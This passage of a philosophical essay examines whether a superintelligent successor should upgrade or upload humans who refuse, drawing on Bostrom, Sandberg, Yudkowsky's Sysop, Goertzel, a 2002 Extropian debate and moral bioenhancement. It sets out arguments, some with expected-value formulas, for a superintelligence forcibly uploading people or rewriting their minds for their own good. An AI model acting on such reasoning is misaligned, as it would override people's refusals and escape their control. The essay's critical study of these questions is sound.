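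The FAQ also asks directly whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would threaten people who aren't augmented. Bostrom answered that modern societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that laws and institutions protect the weak without making everyone equal. He expected enhanced people to form a continuum that overlaps with the unenhanced, instead of a separate species. He pointed out that nine-tenths of us could already band together to massacre or enslave the shortest tenth, and yet this doesn't happen. The same answer appears in version 3.0 of the FAQ, on the website *What is Transhumanism?*

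The example of tall people shows that a coalition that could form often doesn't, but it is weak evidence about a being that could win without a coalition. Bostrom relied on law where power is spread out, but for such a being he relied on design. He wrote that anyone who intends to create a being that could take over the planet has an obligation to ensure that it has humane inclinations. In his view, a superintelligence should have friendliness to humans as its top goal, and before running it, its builders should have to make a strong case that launching it is safer than the alternatives.

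His answer was about slavery, slaughter and discrimination. A successor that forcibly cured people of their limitations would intend none of these and might sincerely consider itself friendly. So unless friendliness is defined to include respect for refusals, it does not protect people who refuse.

Bostrom also suggested that an ideal society might let people form secluded communities to pursue traditional ways of life. He saw that this conflicts with another demand of justice, to protect vulnerable and oppressed people inside them. A posthuman that took both demands seriously couldn't ignore a village of unmodified humans, because someone in it might want the upgrade that the elders refuse on everyone's behalf.

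### Morphological freedom

Sandberg (2001), in *Morphological Freedom*, gave the consent rule a more systematic basis. Anders Sandberg, speaking at a transhumanist conference in Berlin, derived a right to change one's own body from rights that most people already accept:

1. People have a right to life, meaning that others may not prevent them from surviving. Without it, no other right has any meaning.
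2. They have a right to seek happiness, since there is not much point in being free to live if the life cannot be a happy one.
3. They therefore have a right to freedom. They must be able to act in their own interest to survive, and they need room to pursue different ideas of happiness. Even people with the same goals disagree about the best way to reach them, and freedom lets them test and compare their approaches.
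4. Freedom requires a right to one's own body. Someone who controls my body can make me obey, and can change it in ways that affect my pursuit of happiness.
5. Freedom and the right to one's body together give a right to modify it, because happiness or health may require a change. This includes the brain, since thinking is not separate from the body and freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity.

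Sandberg called the right to modify one's own body morphological freedom. It is a negative right, so it forbids interference without obliging anyone to help. If someone wants green skin, nobody may stop them, but nobody has to pay for it either. Nobody may force a change on them, because a forced upgrade, like a ban on upgrades, would give someone else control over their body.

Sandberg gives a political reason why people who want to stay unmodified should also defend other people's right to modify themselves, even though the right to one's own body already rules out forced change. Support for laws that only protect people from coercion depends on how much people fear it. As new treatments become common and familiar, that fear fades, and support for the laws fades with it, even if the danger is still real. A right that covers both changing and refusing to change also has the support of everyone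 who wants to use the new technology, and they have a growing interest in keeping it. Their support therefore helps protect people who don't want to become posthuman.

His main example concerns disability. Suppose that treatments can restore function to many disabled people, and a cost-conscious health official wants to make them compulsory. Many disabled people would welcome a cure. Others have worked hard to live with their condition and see it as part of who they are, so they may experience even the suggestion of a cure as an attack on their dignity. The official would still think that forcing the cure on them was good for society. A successor might also find unmodified humans expensive, and could reason about them in the same way.

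Sandberg thought that banning compulsory treatment would not be enough to protect people from an official who could still accuse those who refuse of being irresponsible and wasting public money. He thought people would also need protection from discrimination and a public morality that tolerates unusual bodies. Unmodified humans would presumably need the same from successors, which would have far more effective ways to pressure them, including persuasion.

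Not all transhumanists accepted the rule that humans should be changed only with their consent. When a reader on a mailing list praised the idea of a "right to remain handicapped", Sandberg replied that some self-professed transhumanists had angered disabled people by rejecting it. The Extropians later argued over forced upgrades, in 2002.

Sandberg's argument about error may be the most relevant to superintelligence. He observed that governments and large organisations, rather than individuals, have committed the worst abuses of biomedicine, and he explained this by saying that centralised power spreads errors. Individuals may make mistakes just as often, but each mistake mostly affects the person who makes it, while a mistaken policy affects everybody. A single successor that upgraded all of humanity would be about as centralised as power can get. It would presumably make fewer mistakes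 than a government, but if its method destroyed something valuable, nobody would remain unmodified to notice the loss. Even a confident successor therefore has a reason to leave some people as they are, but it needs only enough of them for comparison, so the argument doesn't protect everyone who refuses.

Sandberg limited his talk to informed, consenting adults. He set aside mentally ill people, "pre-persons" and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as hard cases, and argued that every ethical system has unclear cases at its edges. Setting them aside is reasonable when discussing tattoos and gene therapy, but an upgrade that turns a human into a posthuman would very likely change what the person wants, so most of the changes at issue here would be hard cases.

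The right would also give unmodified humans only limited protection. A successor could fully respect it and still refuse to feed them, treat their diseases or leave them any sunlight, unless withholding these things violated some other right. Sandberg said that compassion would imply a duty to help, but he did not use compassion to derive the right.

### Building the rule into a machine

These arguments are about how successors ought to behave, and successors might ignore them. In 1998, Yudkowsky considered whether superintelligences would help only those who ask, and called the idea an old stereotype about people who attain wisdom. He said he fully understood the impulse to become a hermit on a mountain and talk only to people who have shaved their heads to show sincerity, but he attributed the expectation that superintelligences would act this way to a failure of imagination.

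This seems right as a criticism of a prediction. Sages in stories keep to themselves for human reasons. They are tired of company, and they know that advice often does harm and that they can do little for most people who come to them. A superintelligence might have none of these reasons, and if it cared about humans at all, it would see much it could do for them.

By 2001, though, Yudkowsky had come to believe that designers could install the rule themselves, in which case they wouldn't need the prediction. His *Creating Friendly AI* sets out to analyse how AI psychology is likely to differ from human psychology, and how far those differences depend on the designers' decisions. Alex_Altair makes the same point in a short online summary of the work, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, which describes AI as unique among powerful technologies because its makers can give it a conscience.

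Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit humans and do not harm them, however intelligent those systems become. His quick summary for human readers, which he did not think precise enough for an AI, included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". If "involuntary" applies to the whole list, an AI would remove only the stupidity that people want to lose, and anyone content with an ordinary mind could keep it. If it applies only to pain, the AI would have to make everyone smarter, even those who objected. The first reading fits better because the list also includes coercion, which the AI would have to use to make unwilling people smarter.

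Consent also affects what counts as harm. Yudkowsky thought most scenarios in which an AI kills a human would be unfriendly, but he asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has explicitly requested it with informed consent. If the answer is no, designers can't protect people with a list of forbidden outcomes, because the AI has to find out what the person wants.

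*Creating Friendly AI* assumes a model called "volition-based Friendliness", according to the Alignment Forum's summary. Under this model, the AI helps people according to their own volition rather than its programmers' view of the good life. It would therefore upgrade someone who wanted to become posthuman and leave their unwilling neighbour alone, and both decisions could follow from the same rule.

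An AI that obeys the rule itself doesn't stop other powerful beings from breaking it. Yudkowsky's most ambitious answer was the Sysop, a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. It is named after the system operators who administer computers. On an ordinary computer, a program has to go through the operating system to overwrite another program's memory, and the operating system can refuse. The Sysop would similarly block harm to anyone who had not consented to it. For example, a woman could upgrade herself, but the Sysop would stop her from upgrading her brother against his will.

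This would solve several of the problems that arise when unmodified humans depend on the self-interest of successors, because the strongest party would be on their side without needing to fear punishment or expect any benefit from them. However, a being with this much power might abuse it. According to the Alignment Forum summary, Yudkowsky thought that the tendency to abuse power came from human evolution and that other minds need not share it, so designers could build an AI without it.

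If he was right, the Sysop would not become corrupt. It could still be mistaken, for instance about what counts as harm or consent, so Sandberg's argument about centralised error fully applies to it. Enforcing consent this way is also awkward, because people who could refuse any upgrade would still have to live under the Sysop. It could not leave any region alone, since a successor there could then do whatever it liked to the people within reach.

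Designers would also have to decide whether the AI may revise the rule. Yudkowsky wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had defined it wrongly, and would redesign itself if somebody later found a better philosophy of friendliness. This is attractive because the programmers will probably have made a mistake somewhere. But an AI that can correct their definition might decide that respect for refusals was one of the mistakes. If they forbid it to reconsider, they must be right about consent the first time, including all the hard cases that Sandberg set aside.

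Someone might refuse an upgrade because of a factual error. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where the Dexters and the Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want to minimise accidents, so a friendly traffic controller should find out which side is safer and use that one. Suppose someone refuses an upgrade only because they wrongly believe it would hurt. The AI can tell them it wouldn't, but if they don't believe this, the AI has to choose between their actual refusal and the answer they would give if they knew the facts. Yudkowsky later tried to settle this problem with the idea of extrapolated volition.

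### Choice as one value among three

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), Ben Goertzel gave consent a less secure place. Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, used "Transcension" to mean a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by technology. He worked out, in stages, a principle to guide what comes afterwards.

Maximising happiness alone might produce a universe of one wave of bliss, with nothing we would recognise as a mind. Goertzel therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. This rules out unchanging bliss but puts humans at risk, because they are far from maximally happy and, as he put it, "basically begging to be transcended". A superintelligence that cared only about happiness and growth could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better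 ones. So he added choice, and called the combination the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth. Under it, beings should be allowed to choose unhappiness over happiness and stagnation over growth.

Goertzel compared this principle with several others, which differ in how they treat a human who says no.

| Principle | What matters | What happens to a human who refuses an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Joyous Growth | Happiness and growth | The refusal has no weight of its own, and the human race probably does not continue |
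| Voluntary Joyous Growth | Happiness, growth and choice, weighed together | The refusal counts, but other values can outweigh it |
| Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism | Choice first; happiness and growth settle conflicts | The refusal stands unless it conflicts with another being's choice |
| Human Preservationism | The survival of the human race | They remain human, but so must everyone who wanted the upgrade |

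Goertzel preferred Voluntary Joyous Growth, and said that its three values have to be weighted because they can conflict. He gave no formula, but a simple one shows what this implies. Suppose an upgrade would increase happiness by *H* and growth by *G*, while imposing it would reduce choice by *C*. If the three values have weights *h*, *g* and *c*, a successor that adds them up should force the upgrade whenever

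*hH* + *gG* > *cC*.

Goertzel mentions Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, whose robots value human happiness infinitely and human will not at all, so *c* is zero for them. Even a positive *c* gives only limited protection, because *H* and *G* depend on how good the upgrade is, and a refusal counts for less as successors get better at upgrading people. A successor that can offer a slightly better memory may have to accept a refusal. If it can offer a million years of joyful discovery, the left side could be enormous, while the right side is still the penalty for overriding one person once.

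*C* might not even be positive. A posthuman has far more options than a human does, so a successor that counted choices over a whole lifetime could conclude that forcing the upgrade increases choice. To prevent this, Goertzel would need to treat each choice as something to respect rather than maximise the total number of choices. He wrote that the choices of individual humans would be "respected and figured into the equation", which allows both readings, although they conflict if the equation favours overriding someone's choice.

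Goertzel proposed that when wills conflict, the being whose choice would add more happiness and growth to the universe should win. Under this rule, if a human wants to keep a valley as it is and a successor wants to turn it into a larger mind, the successor will nearly always win. Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism settles conflicts the same way, but it puts choice first, so someone who wants only to be left alone and has nothing that anyone else needs can refuse change forever. Goertzel considered this a drawback. He imagined minds all retreating into private video games and turning down every chance to grow until the end of time, and he wanted a principle flexible enough to avoid that.

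He hoped such conflicts would be rare, because the universe is large and successors could build wonderful things in parts nobody cares about. Preserving what already exists would prevent new things only in a "full" universe, where everything matters to somebody. He said he would choose growth in that case.

Goertzel also doubted that a stricter rule would last. He expected an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself to lose specific instructions such as "Be nice to humans", and thought abstract principles had a better chance of surviving. This was an intuition, and he proposed testing it on simple self-modifying systems. If he was right, a rule such as "Never alter a human brain without permission" would protect people well but might not survive the rewriting. Designers could instead use "value choice", which might survive, but it would give a successor much less guidance about what to do with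 a particular human who refuses.

Goertzel tried to make the principle harder to lose by building it into Novamente's structure. The system consists of many agents that make their own choices within overall limits, and he thought this embedded the value of choice in the mind. That inference is doubtful, because a mind whose parts are free need not care about the freedom of anyone outside it, just as a company can give its departments independence and still treat its customers badly.

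Goertzel considered a "Singularity Steward" as a fallback in case self-improving AI looked too dangerous. This AI would be somewhat smarter than humans, would not try to improve itself, and would keep the human condition roughly as it is. It could let people live as they liked in small city-states and intervene only against threats to everyone's existence. In extreme cases, however, it might alter the brains of researchers who were determined to launch their own superintelligence. Its purpose would be to protect others, so this would not be paternalism, but it is the kind of forced change that Sandberg's right forbids. A Sysop would not need to do this, because it controls the matter the researchers would have to use and could stop the project without altering their minds. However, people would have to trust a Sysop with even more power.

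Goertzel did not think anyone could guarantee life on Earth as it is to everyone who wants it. That left the builders three options: lie and promise it anyway, persuade people that the rewards justify the risk, or go ahead against most people's wishes. He chose persuasion because he valued choice, and he hoped the majority would come to agree. But a majority cannot consent for the people it outvotes. They would go through the Transcension without having agreed to it, and they are the people a consent rule is supposed to protect.

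### Agreeing to what one cannot imagine

Even a successor that accepted the rule would have to decide when a person's answer counts. Bostrom wrote that people should shape their lives according to their *informed* wishes, and listed ways of helping them choose well, including education, public debate and, potentially, drugs or devices that improve thinking. He also wrote that posthumans may have experiences and thoughts that human brains cannot accommodate. If so, perhaps nobody can make a fully informed choice about becoming posthuman without first becoming at least partly posthuman.

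Goertzel found a similar problem when he examined a proposal by Rafal Smigrodzki, a fellow participant in an online discussion, to "find rules that will be accepted". Minds often accept rules that are bad for them even by their own standards, out of ignorance or self-delusion. Goertzel therefore concluded that an ethic based only on acceptance also required the minds accepting the rules to become steadily more knowledgeable, intelligent and self-aware.

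Defenders of the consent rule can resist this because the rule treats changing and staying the same differently. If a surgeon can't explain an operation to a competent adult, that doesn't entitle her to perform it without his consent, so she has to leave him as he is. If humans can't understand posthuman life well enough to agree to it, the same rule would forbid upgrading even many people who ask for it, which transhumanists would hate. Defenders of the rule could accept less than full understanding from volunteers, as doctors do now. They could also let people change in small steps, each understandable from the one before, and leave anyone who refuses the first step as they are.

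Requiring consent has a drawback, which Bostrom's figures help to show. He noted that about 150,000 people die every day, so delaying life extension by a week would mean about a million deaths. He was arguing for faster research, not for forcing treatment on anybody. But a successor that required consent would have to let some people die because they had refused treatment, even if it could prevent all these deaths and counted them as he did.

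## The case for upgrading humans whether or not they agree

Some transhumanists thought that a compassionate superintelligence would not let people die just because they had refused help. In April 2002, members of the Extropians' mailing list argued over whether such a superintelligence should move everyone into a simulation without asking. Their posts are short and partly joking, but they contain two of the main arguments for forced upgrades, which are that people would be better off and that they will otherwise destroy themselves or one another. Defenders of forced upgrades can add that parents don't wait for a child's consent before educating or vaccinating them.

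### The Extropian debate of April 2002

A list member who signed himself spike66 started the debate after a recent conference where he and others had discussed how suddenly superintelligence might arrive. In the most sudden version, an AI writes the rest of its software in a few minutes, then uploads every sentient creature into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. He wondered what would happen to the AI researchers inside. They would be puzzled if their work never succeeded, and if it did, the simulation would have to contain another simulation.

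Yudkowsky replied that any true superintelligence could do this, but that he knew of only one person, Michael Anissimov, who had talked about doing it to people who refused. In Yudkowsky's account, the superintelligence would move them into a mock-up of ordinary life to save computing resources, rather than for their own good. He added that Anissimov might have changed his mind since. Yudkowsky thought the proposal violated Friendliness, which he capitalized to refer to the theory in *Creating Friendly AI*, as he later explained to a newcomer.

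Lee Corbin made a paternalistic case for uploading in *Definitions of friendliness?* (2002). He deeply hoped that a superintelligence would be considerate enough to upload everyone, because they would be better off "whether they realize it or not". At the very least, they would get a life they couldn't distinguish from their present one, with no chance of it ending and probably fewer annoyances such as red lights on the way to work.

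Corbin did not insist on secrecy. He agreed with Samantha Atkins's earlier answer to the puzzle about the researchers, which was that the AI could tell them and everyone else "who would not be damaged by knowing". This is more honest than Anissimov's mock-up, although the AI would still decide who could cope with knowing.

Yudkowsky answered that uploading people without their consent, as an alternative to exterminating them, would be "friendly, but not Friendly". He said the same of an AI that takes 99% of the universe for itself and gives the rest to humans who live inside it and get its help on request. Another list member, Eugen Leitl, took the disagreement as proof that nobody agreed on what friendliness was. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed otherwise, and that he needed to get only the structure of Friendliness right, while the AI would have to get the content right. But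 an AI built that way might examine the question and side with Corbin, despite Yudkowsky's objection.

In a passage that Atkins quoted, Robert Bradbury objected that uploading people against their will would violate the Extropian principle of self-direction. He argued that some people might prefer to develop on their own into Aristoi, the godlike rulers in a science-fiction novel by Walter Jon Williams, and could not do so if an AI confined them. He also said he would want to think hard before accepting such confinement himself: "I got out of one womb, I'm not about to climb back into one."

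Two months earlier, Bradbury had been less careful about other people's self-direction. In a discussion of how uploads would treat humans still on Earth, he promised to keep an uploaded copy of a list member called Wayne, but would not guarantee him any computing time. He thought the goals of near-gods would probably override those of people who were not yet posthuman. He then jokingly asked Wayne to name the worst moment of his life so that he could have it replayed endlessly. The possibility of such treatment is a good reason not to want anyone else to hold a copy of you.

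Atkins answered Bradbury by asking what he would do about a madman who will destroy himself and others and is too mad to agree to treatment. He could treat the man, kill him, restrain him or let nature take its course. She then asked him to suppose that many humans are like this, that they refuse the cure because it would change their sense of self more than they could bear, and that they are destructive enough to destroy saner people along with themselves.

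Her superintelligence would prefer to give everyone time and space to grow out of the madness or be slowly led out of it. At a minimum, she expected it to keep scans of everybody, accurate to a fraction of a second, and use them to bring people back after a calamity, perhaps in different circumstances. She thought this might be easier to do well in a simulation. Corbin agreed completely and called failing to do it "no less than criminal". He asked whether anyone could in good conscience leave people adrift on a raft at sea, or decline to resurrect prehistoric humans if that became possible.

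A backup is a much smaller intervention than an upgrade, since it changes nothing about the living person. But when Sandberg and Atkins discussed backups in September 2001, Sandberg objected even to those, because he did not believe he had a right to anybody else's mental state. He said that as a posthuman superintelligence he would reward constructive behaviour and discourage the irrational kind, but would not be entitled to use force or rewrite people directly, "even if I was Omega itself". Atkins agreed that stored people should decide whether to come back, and suggested running the backup to ask them, though running it would already bring them back. She also asked whether one should always honour a wish to die formed by an ailing mind, or heal the mind first. By April 2002, her example of ailing minds included much of humanity.

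### Better off, whether they realise it or not

Corbin's case rests on benefit, and it needs four steps:

1. The person survives the upgrade.
2. The upgrade makes that person's life much better, even if the person doesn't believe it will.
3. A being that can greatly improve someone's life has a strong reason to do so.
4. A refusal that rests on a mistake does not outweigh that reason.

Anyone who thinks that uploading only makes a copy will reject the first step and find Corbin's proposal horrifying. The superintelligence might itself be unsure whether people survive, in which case the size of the benefit becomes a problem. Suppose a person has 40 years left, uploading would give them a million, and *q* is the probability that they survive the process. A superintelligence that simply maximises expected years of life uploads them if

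*q* × 1,000,000 > 40,

that is, if *q* is greater than one in 25,000. It would go ahead even if it were 99.99% sure that uploading is fatal. A volunteer may take that gamble, but doing it to everyone is worse than imposing billions of separate gambles, because they would all have the same result. If uploading kills one person for this reason, it kills everybody.

David Pearce, a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, offers an ambitious version of the second step. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argued that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. A common objection is that pain is useful because it makes us take our hand off a hot stove. Pearce would keep the differences between better and worse experiences but raise the whole scale. If someone's feelings now run from −10 to +10,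 they might instead run from +20 to +40. Touching the stove would no longer hurt, but the person would still avoid it because it would feel much worse than a warm bath.

If this is possible, it is hard to deny that it would be very good for most people. But an argument that suffering is bad doesn't settle what to do about an adult who would rather keep the ability to suffer. Some people want to grieve when a friend dies, and would feel disloyal if they were only less cheerful than usual at the funeral.

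Such people may only be attached to what they are used to, an error psychologists call status quo bias. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for it. If somebody thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether lowering it would be good. Somebody who thinks that would be bad too must believe that our present intelligence is at or near the best possible level, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Unless they can explain it, we have reason to suspect bias.

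A good explanation might be that evolution has tuned a trait so that a change in either direction does harm, or that the change itself is difficult or risky. To deal with the difficulty and risk of changing, Bostrom and Ord added a second test. Imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and will lower everyone's intelligence, so scientists give people a therapy that raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they have ever been. If we wouldn't add a new poison to the water to keep them as they are, it's hard to see why we should object to making them cleverer in the first place.

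A similar test supports Corbin's case. If people had always lived as software, with no risk of dying, few would accept an offer to move into bodies that wear out after eighty years. This suggests that much of the resistance to uploading comes from familiarity rather than from any advantage of having a body, although people who doubt they would survive the move have a reason to resist that doesn't depend on bias.

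Even if every refusal failed these tests, that wouldn't justify forcing people to upgrade. The tests assess whether a change would have good consequences, not who may impose it. People stay in the wrong job or town because of the same bias, and we don't think this entitles others to make them leave. A person can also refuse change in either direction without being mistaken. A man who wouldn't exchange his wife for a better or worse one doesn't have to believe that she is the best possible wife. He may care about her in particular, and people may care in the same way about their own minds and bodies.

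This is why the fourth step is the weakest. It treats every refusal as a failed attempt to work out what is best. Some refusals are, and the superintelligence can point out the error. But other people may understand the offer well enough and still not want it. Their refusal is a decision about their own lives, and telling them they would be better off does not answer it.

### Rescuing people from themselves and each other

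Atkins's argument can do without any claim that upgraded life is wonderful. It needs only these premises:

1. Some people, left as they are, will destroy themselves or others.
2. The condition that makes them dangerous also makes them refuse the cure.
3. When such people refuse, others may do whatever is necessary to prevent the harm.
4. Changing their minds is necessary.

Corbin's raft analogy adds less to this argument than it seems to. Castaways nearly always want to be rescued, so rescuing them needs no argument about consent. A closer comparison to upgrading people without their agreement is a castaway who refuses rescue. The crew should probably take him aboard anyway if he is delirious from thirst, but they should leave him if he has a working boat and prefers to stay at sea.

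The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a similar argument about ordinary humans with access to modern weapons. As *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* recounts, they argued in 2008 that science increases our power to destroy faster than our morality improves, and that we risk "ultimate harm", meaning humanity destroying itself. They proposed research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical means to make people behave better. They thought everyone should have to take it if it ever became safe and effective, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes them comparing it to "education or fluoride in the water".

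Some invented figures show how strong this reason is. In a world of eight billion people, suppose that one in a million would destroy civilisation given the means, and that each of these has a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding in any year. With *n* such people, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

With 8,000 dangerous people, this chance is about 55%. If everyone else volunteers for treatment but only half of the dangerous people do, it is still about 33%, so even a very popular voluntary programme could achieve little. A compulsory treatment that fails on one person in a thousand would leave eight dangerous people and reduce the chance to less than 0.1%.

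However, nobody has a treatment that works on 999 people in a thousand. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* points out that brain stimulation is likely to affect only particular capacities, and not always for the better. For instance, more empathy may make people kinder to their own group and harsher in retaliating against outsiders. Persson and Savulescu conceded that very little was possible in practice, and *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reports that their later work moved away from universal compulsion.

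In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the British bioethicist John Harris attacked the proposal at several points. He first disputed its proponents' claim that causing great harm is much easier than doing equal good. They had cited a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in minutes, and said that one can almost never save 32 lives in the same time. Harris replied that someone who raises the alarm when a school is on fire does so, as did the passenger who stopped a bomber on an airliner carrying 290 people in 2009. These are fair counterexamples, but they don't remove the danger, because such rescues depend on someone being in the right place and a single failure can do irreversible harm.

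Harris's more important objection concerned freedom. He drew on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He argued that people who cannot do wrong do not choose to do right: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He also feared that a treatment for bad emotions would remove good ones too. Someone who lost the ability to feel strong aversion might no longer feel it toward a torturer.

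Tom Douglas, who defends some forms of moral enhancement, replied in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that only some treatments threaten freedom. A drug that gives you a powerful new desire to donate to charity may restrict your true self, but a drug need not do so if it removes emotional biases from your moral reasoning or a temptation to act against your own sincere judgement. Persson and Savulescu argued in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that if we can be free even when our actions are fully determined, then a treatment that makes us act more reliably on our moral beliefs leaves us free. They added that if freedom requires that nothing fully determines what we do, then the treatment can never be fully effective, so some of our freedom will survive it.

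These are good replies to the claim that treated people would be unfree afterwards, but they do not show that anyone may force the treatment on people. A surgeon who cures a patient's paralysis after the patient has refused the operation has assaulted him, even though the cure gives him more freedom than he had.

The God Machine, a thought experiment that Savulescu and Persson introduced in 2012, is the version closest to a posthuman successor. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) describes it as a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. If somebody is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It doesn't prevent petty theft, because interfering with freedom is itself bad and is justified only to prevent something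 worse.

Harris found this horrific. He had compared a person with a similar mechanism in her brain to someone in a room who doesn't know the door is locked and so isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu replied that someone who wants to stay and never tries the door still stays freely, because the lock plays no part in the decision. In the same way, someone who never intends to kill anybody is just as free and praiseworthy with the machine running, since it never acts on them. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) still asked whether anything could count as moral enhancement if it left people unable to choose to try to be good.

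Persson and Savulescu's reply about the locked room works for people in whose decisions the machine never intervenes. A would-be murderer whose decision the machine has replaced does lose freedom, though few people will regret that. The reply also doesn't support Corbin's superintelligence, which would forcibly upgrade everyone and so would not leave most minds as they were.

Harris also asked how anyone would regulate such a machine. Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly might review which acts it prevents, but that some acts should stay forbidden permanently. If members were about to decide to allow one of these, the machine would intervene by changing the minds of the legislators who supervise it.

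People in that world might at least know that the machine exists. Parker Crutchfield, in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), argued that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, then the authorities should administer it without people's knowledge. He treated such a programme as a matter of public health, and argued that secrecy would serve liberty, utility, equality and autonomy better than openness. Secrecy has some appeal, because an open programme has to find people who refuse and punish or restrain them, whereas a secret one lets people go on with their lives. But people who don't know about a programme can't report side effects, campaign against it or vote it out. If the treatment harmed loyalty or courage, as Harris feared, they wouldn't know where to look for the cause. Crutchfield's claim is conditional, so a reader who finds the secret programme intolerable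 can take it as an argument against compulsion.

A narrower proposal fits Atkins's madman better. *The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths* (Sirgiovanni and Garasic, 2020) reports that the philosophers Baccarini and Malatesti defended coercive treatment only for people diagnosed as psychopaths, and tried to justify it with reasons drawn from the psychopath's own outlook. Their proposal at least requires diagnosing each person, whereas Atkins's argument requires a diagnosis of "many humans" by a being that may see all of us as unwell.

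The claim that changing minds is necessary is the step that fails most clearly. Atkins's own list of options included keeping the madman from doing harm, which becomes easier the more powerful the rescuer is. Human governments that fear a biological attack might have no defence except to make people less willing to launch one, but a successor that can rewrite eight billion brains can presumably disable weapons instead.

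Yudkowsky drew this distinction in June 2002, in another argument with Leitl about the Sysop. Leitl said such a being could stop a harmful act either by blocking it physically or by predicting it and adjusting the person's planning so that the thought never arose. He considered absolute enforcement evil either way. Yudkowsky thought physical blocking was fine, and compared it to threatening a gunman with life in prison, except that it works better and frightens nobody. But he called adjusting someone's planning "entirely evil". By that standard, the God Machine's intervention is wrong even when it prevents a murder.

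Blocking a dangerous act doesn't help someone who endangers only themselves, for instance by refusing a cure for ageing. But for such a person, the rescue argument becomes the argument from benefit again and faces the same difficulties about refusal.

### Raising people as parents raise children

Persson and Savulescu's comparison with education suggests an argument for upgrading humans that does not depend on the threat of a madman or a catastrophe. Parents who waited for a child's consent before teaching it to read would be neglectful, because the child cannot yet judge the matter and needs to learn to read to have a full life. If unmodified humans are to posthumans as children are to adults, then successors that left us alone would also be neglectful.

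Harris's position shows how much moral improvement without consent people already accept. He thought the reliable methods were the old ones, such as teaching children right from wrong and instilling habits of respect for others. All of these work on people who never agreed to them. His opponents can reasonably ask why, if it is acceptable to instill a habit through ten years of upbringing, using a drug to instill the same habit in an afternoon is an attack on freedom.

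Teaching a child differs from upgrading a person partly because the child can argue with the teacher and may grow up to reject most of what the teacher said. Many people raised in a strict religion leave it. An upgrade that directly changes what a person wants may leave nobody able to reject it. Vaccination doesn't have this problem, but it only keeps a child healthy enough to become the adult they were going to be, whereas posthuman upgrades would make them something else.

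George Dvorsky, a Canadian transhumanist, extended the argument to other species. In *All Together Now* (2008), he argued that humans will have a duty to "uplift" animals such as great apes, which means using biotechnology to raise their intelligence to something like the human level. He drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for society if they did not know what position they would occupy in it. Dvorsky thought that if you didn't know whether you would be born a human or a chimpanzee, you would want chimpanzees to have the abilities that let humans run their own lives. He also thought we could presume the animals' consent.

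If that argument is sound, it is a problem for humans who want to stay unmodified, because a successor could make almost the same argument for upgrading them. Uplifting animals is open to several objections. The first attempts would probably fail and produce animals that suffer. A chimpanzee able to read would belong to neither chimpanzee society nor ours. And humans would be setting a standard for a good life that they already meet.

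The most important difference between unmodified humans and chimpanzees is that humans can refuse an upgrade. Consent may be presumed when a being cannot answer, as doctors do with an unconscious patient, but not when it has answered. To override a human refusal, a successor would have to show that humans are no more able to make this decision than a child is. This is the weakest step in the upbringing argument, and it depends on whether a large gap in ability is enough to justify treating competent adults as children.

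The argument is much stronger for actual children. Uplift would most plausibly work on embryos, changing the next generation of apes but no living ape. A successor could likewise respect every adult human's refusal while upgrading every newborn, and unmodified humanity would end within about a century. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* asks whether parents should decide on such treatments for their children. Letting them decide means a child who would have wanted the upgrade may grow up without it, but overruling them means their right to stay human lasts only one generation.

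### Aliens who want to abolish pain

Yudkowsky put most of these arguments into a novella, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), in which a human spaceship meets two alien species at once. The Babyeaters eat most of their children, who are conscious and do not want to die. The adults regard this practice as the foundation of morality. The Superhappies, who are far more advanced than humans, have removed pain from their lives and are as appalled by human suffering as the humans are by the Babyeaters.

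The human crew want to stop the Babyeaters, by force if necessary, so they have rejected the principle that every species should decide for itself how to live. They can't reasonably appeal to that principle when the Superhappies then propose to change all three species. The Babyeaters would eat only young that have not yet become conscious. Humans would lose pain, along with things like embarrassment and heartbreak. In return, the Superhappies would adopt some human values, and both they and the humans would take up a harmless version of eating babies.

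The benefit argument applies to unmodified humans largely as Corbin claims. They would be happier after the upgrade and might well be glad of it, however much that later approval should count. The reversal test is also a problem for those who refuse. They would not agree to feel more pain than they do now, so they need some reason to think the present amount is about right. Some could reply that they value particular griefs and struggles without claiming that the total is ideal, and if so, their refusal is not simply a mistake.

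But the humans want to stop the Babyeaters in order to rescue children who are about to die. The parents' consent is irrelevant because the parents are doing the killing. An adult human who wants to keep the capacity for grief is doing nothing comparable to anyone else, so the humans can consistently stop the Babyeaters and still refuse to give up their own pain.

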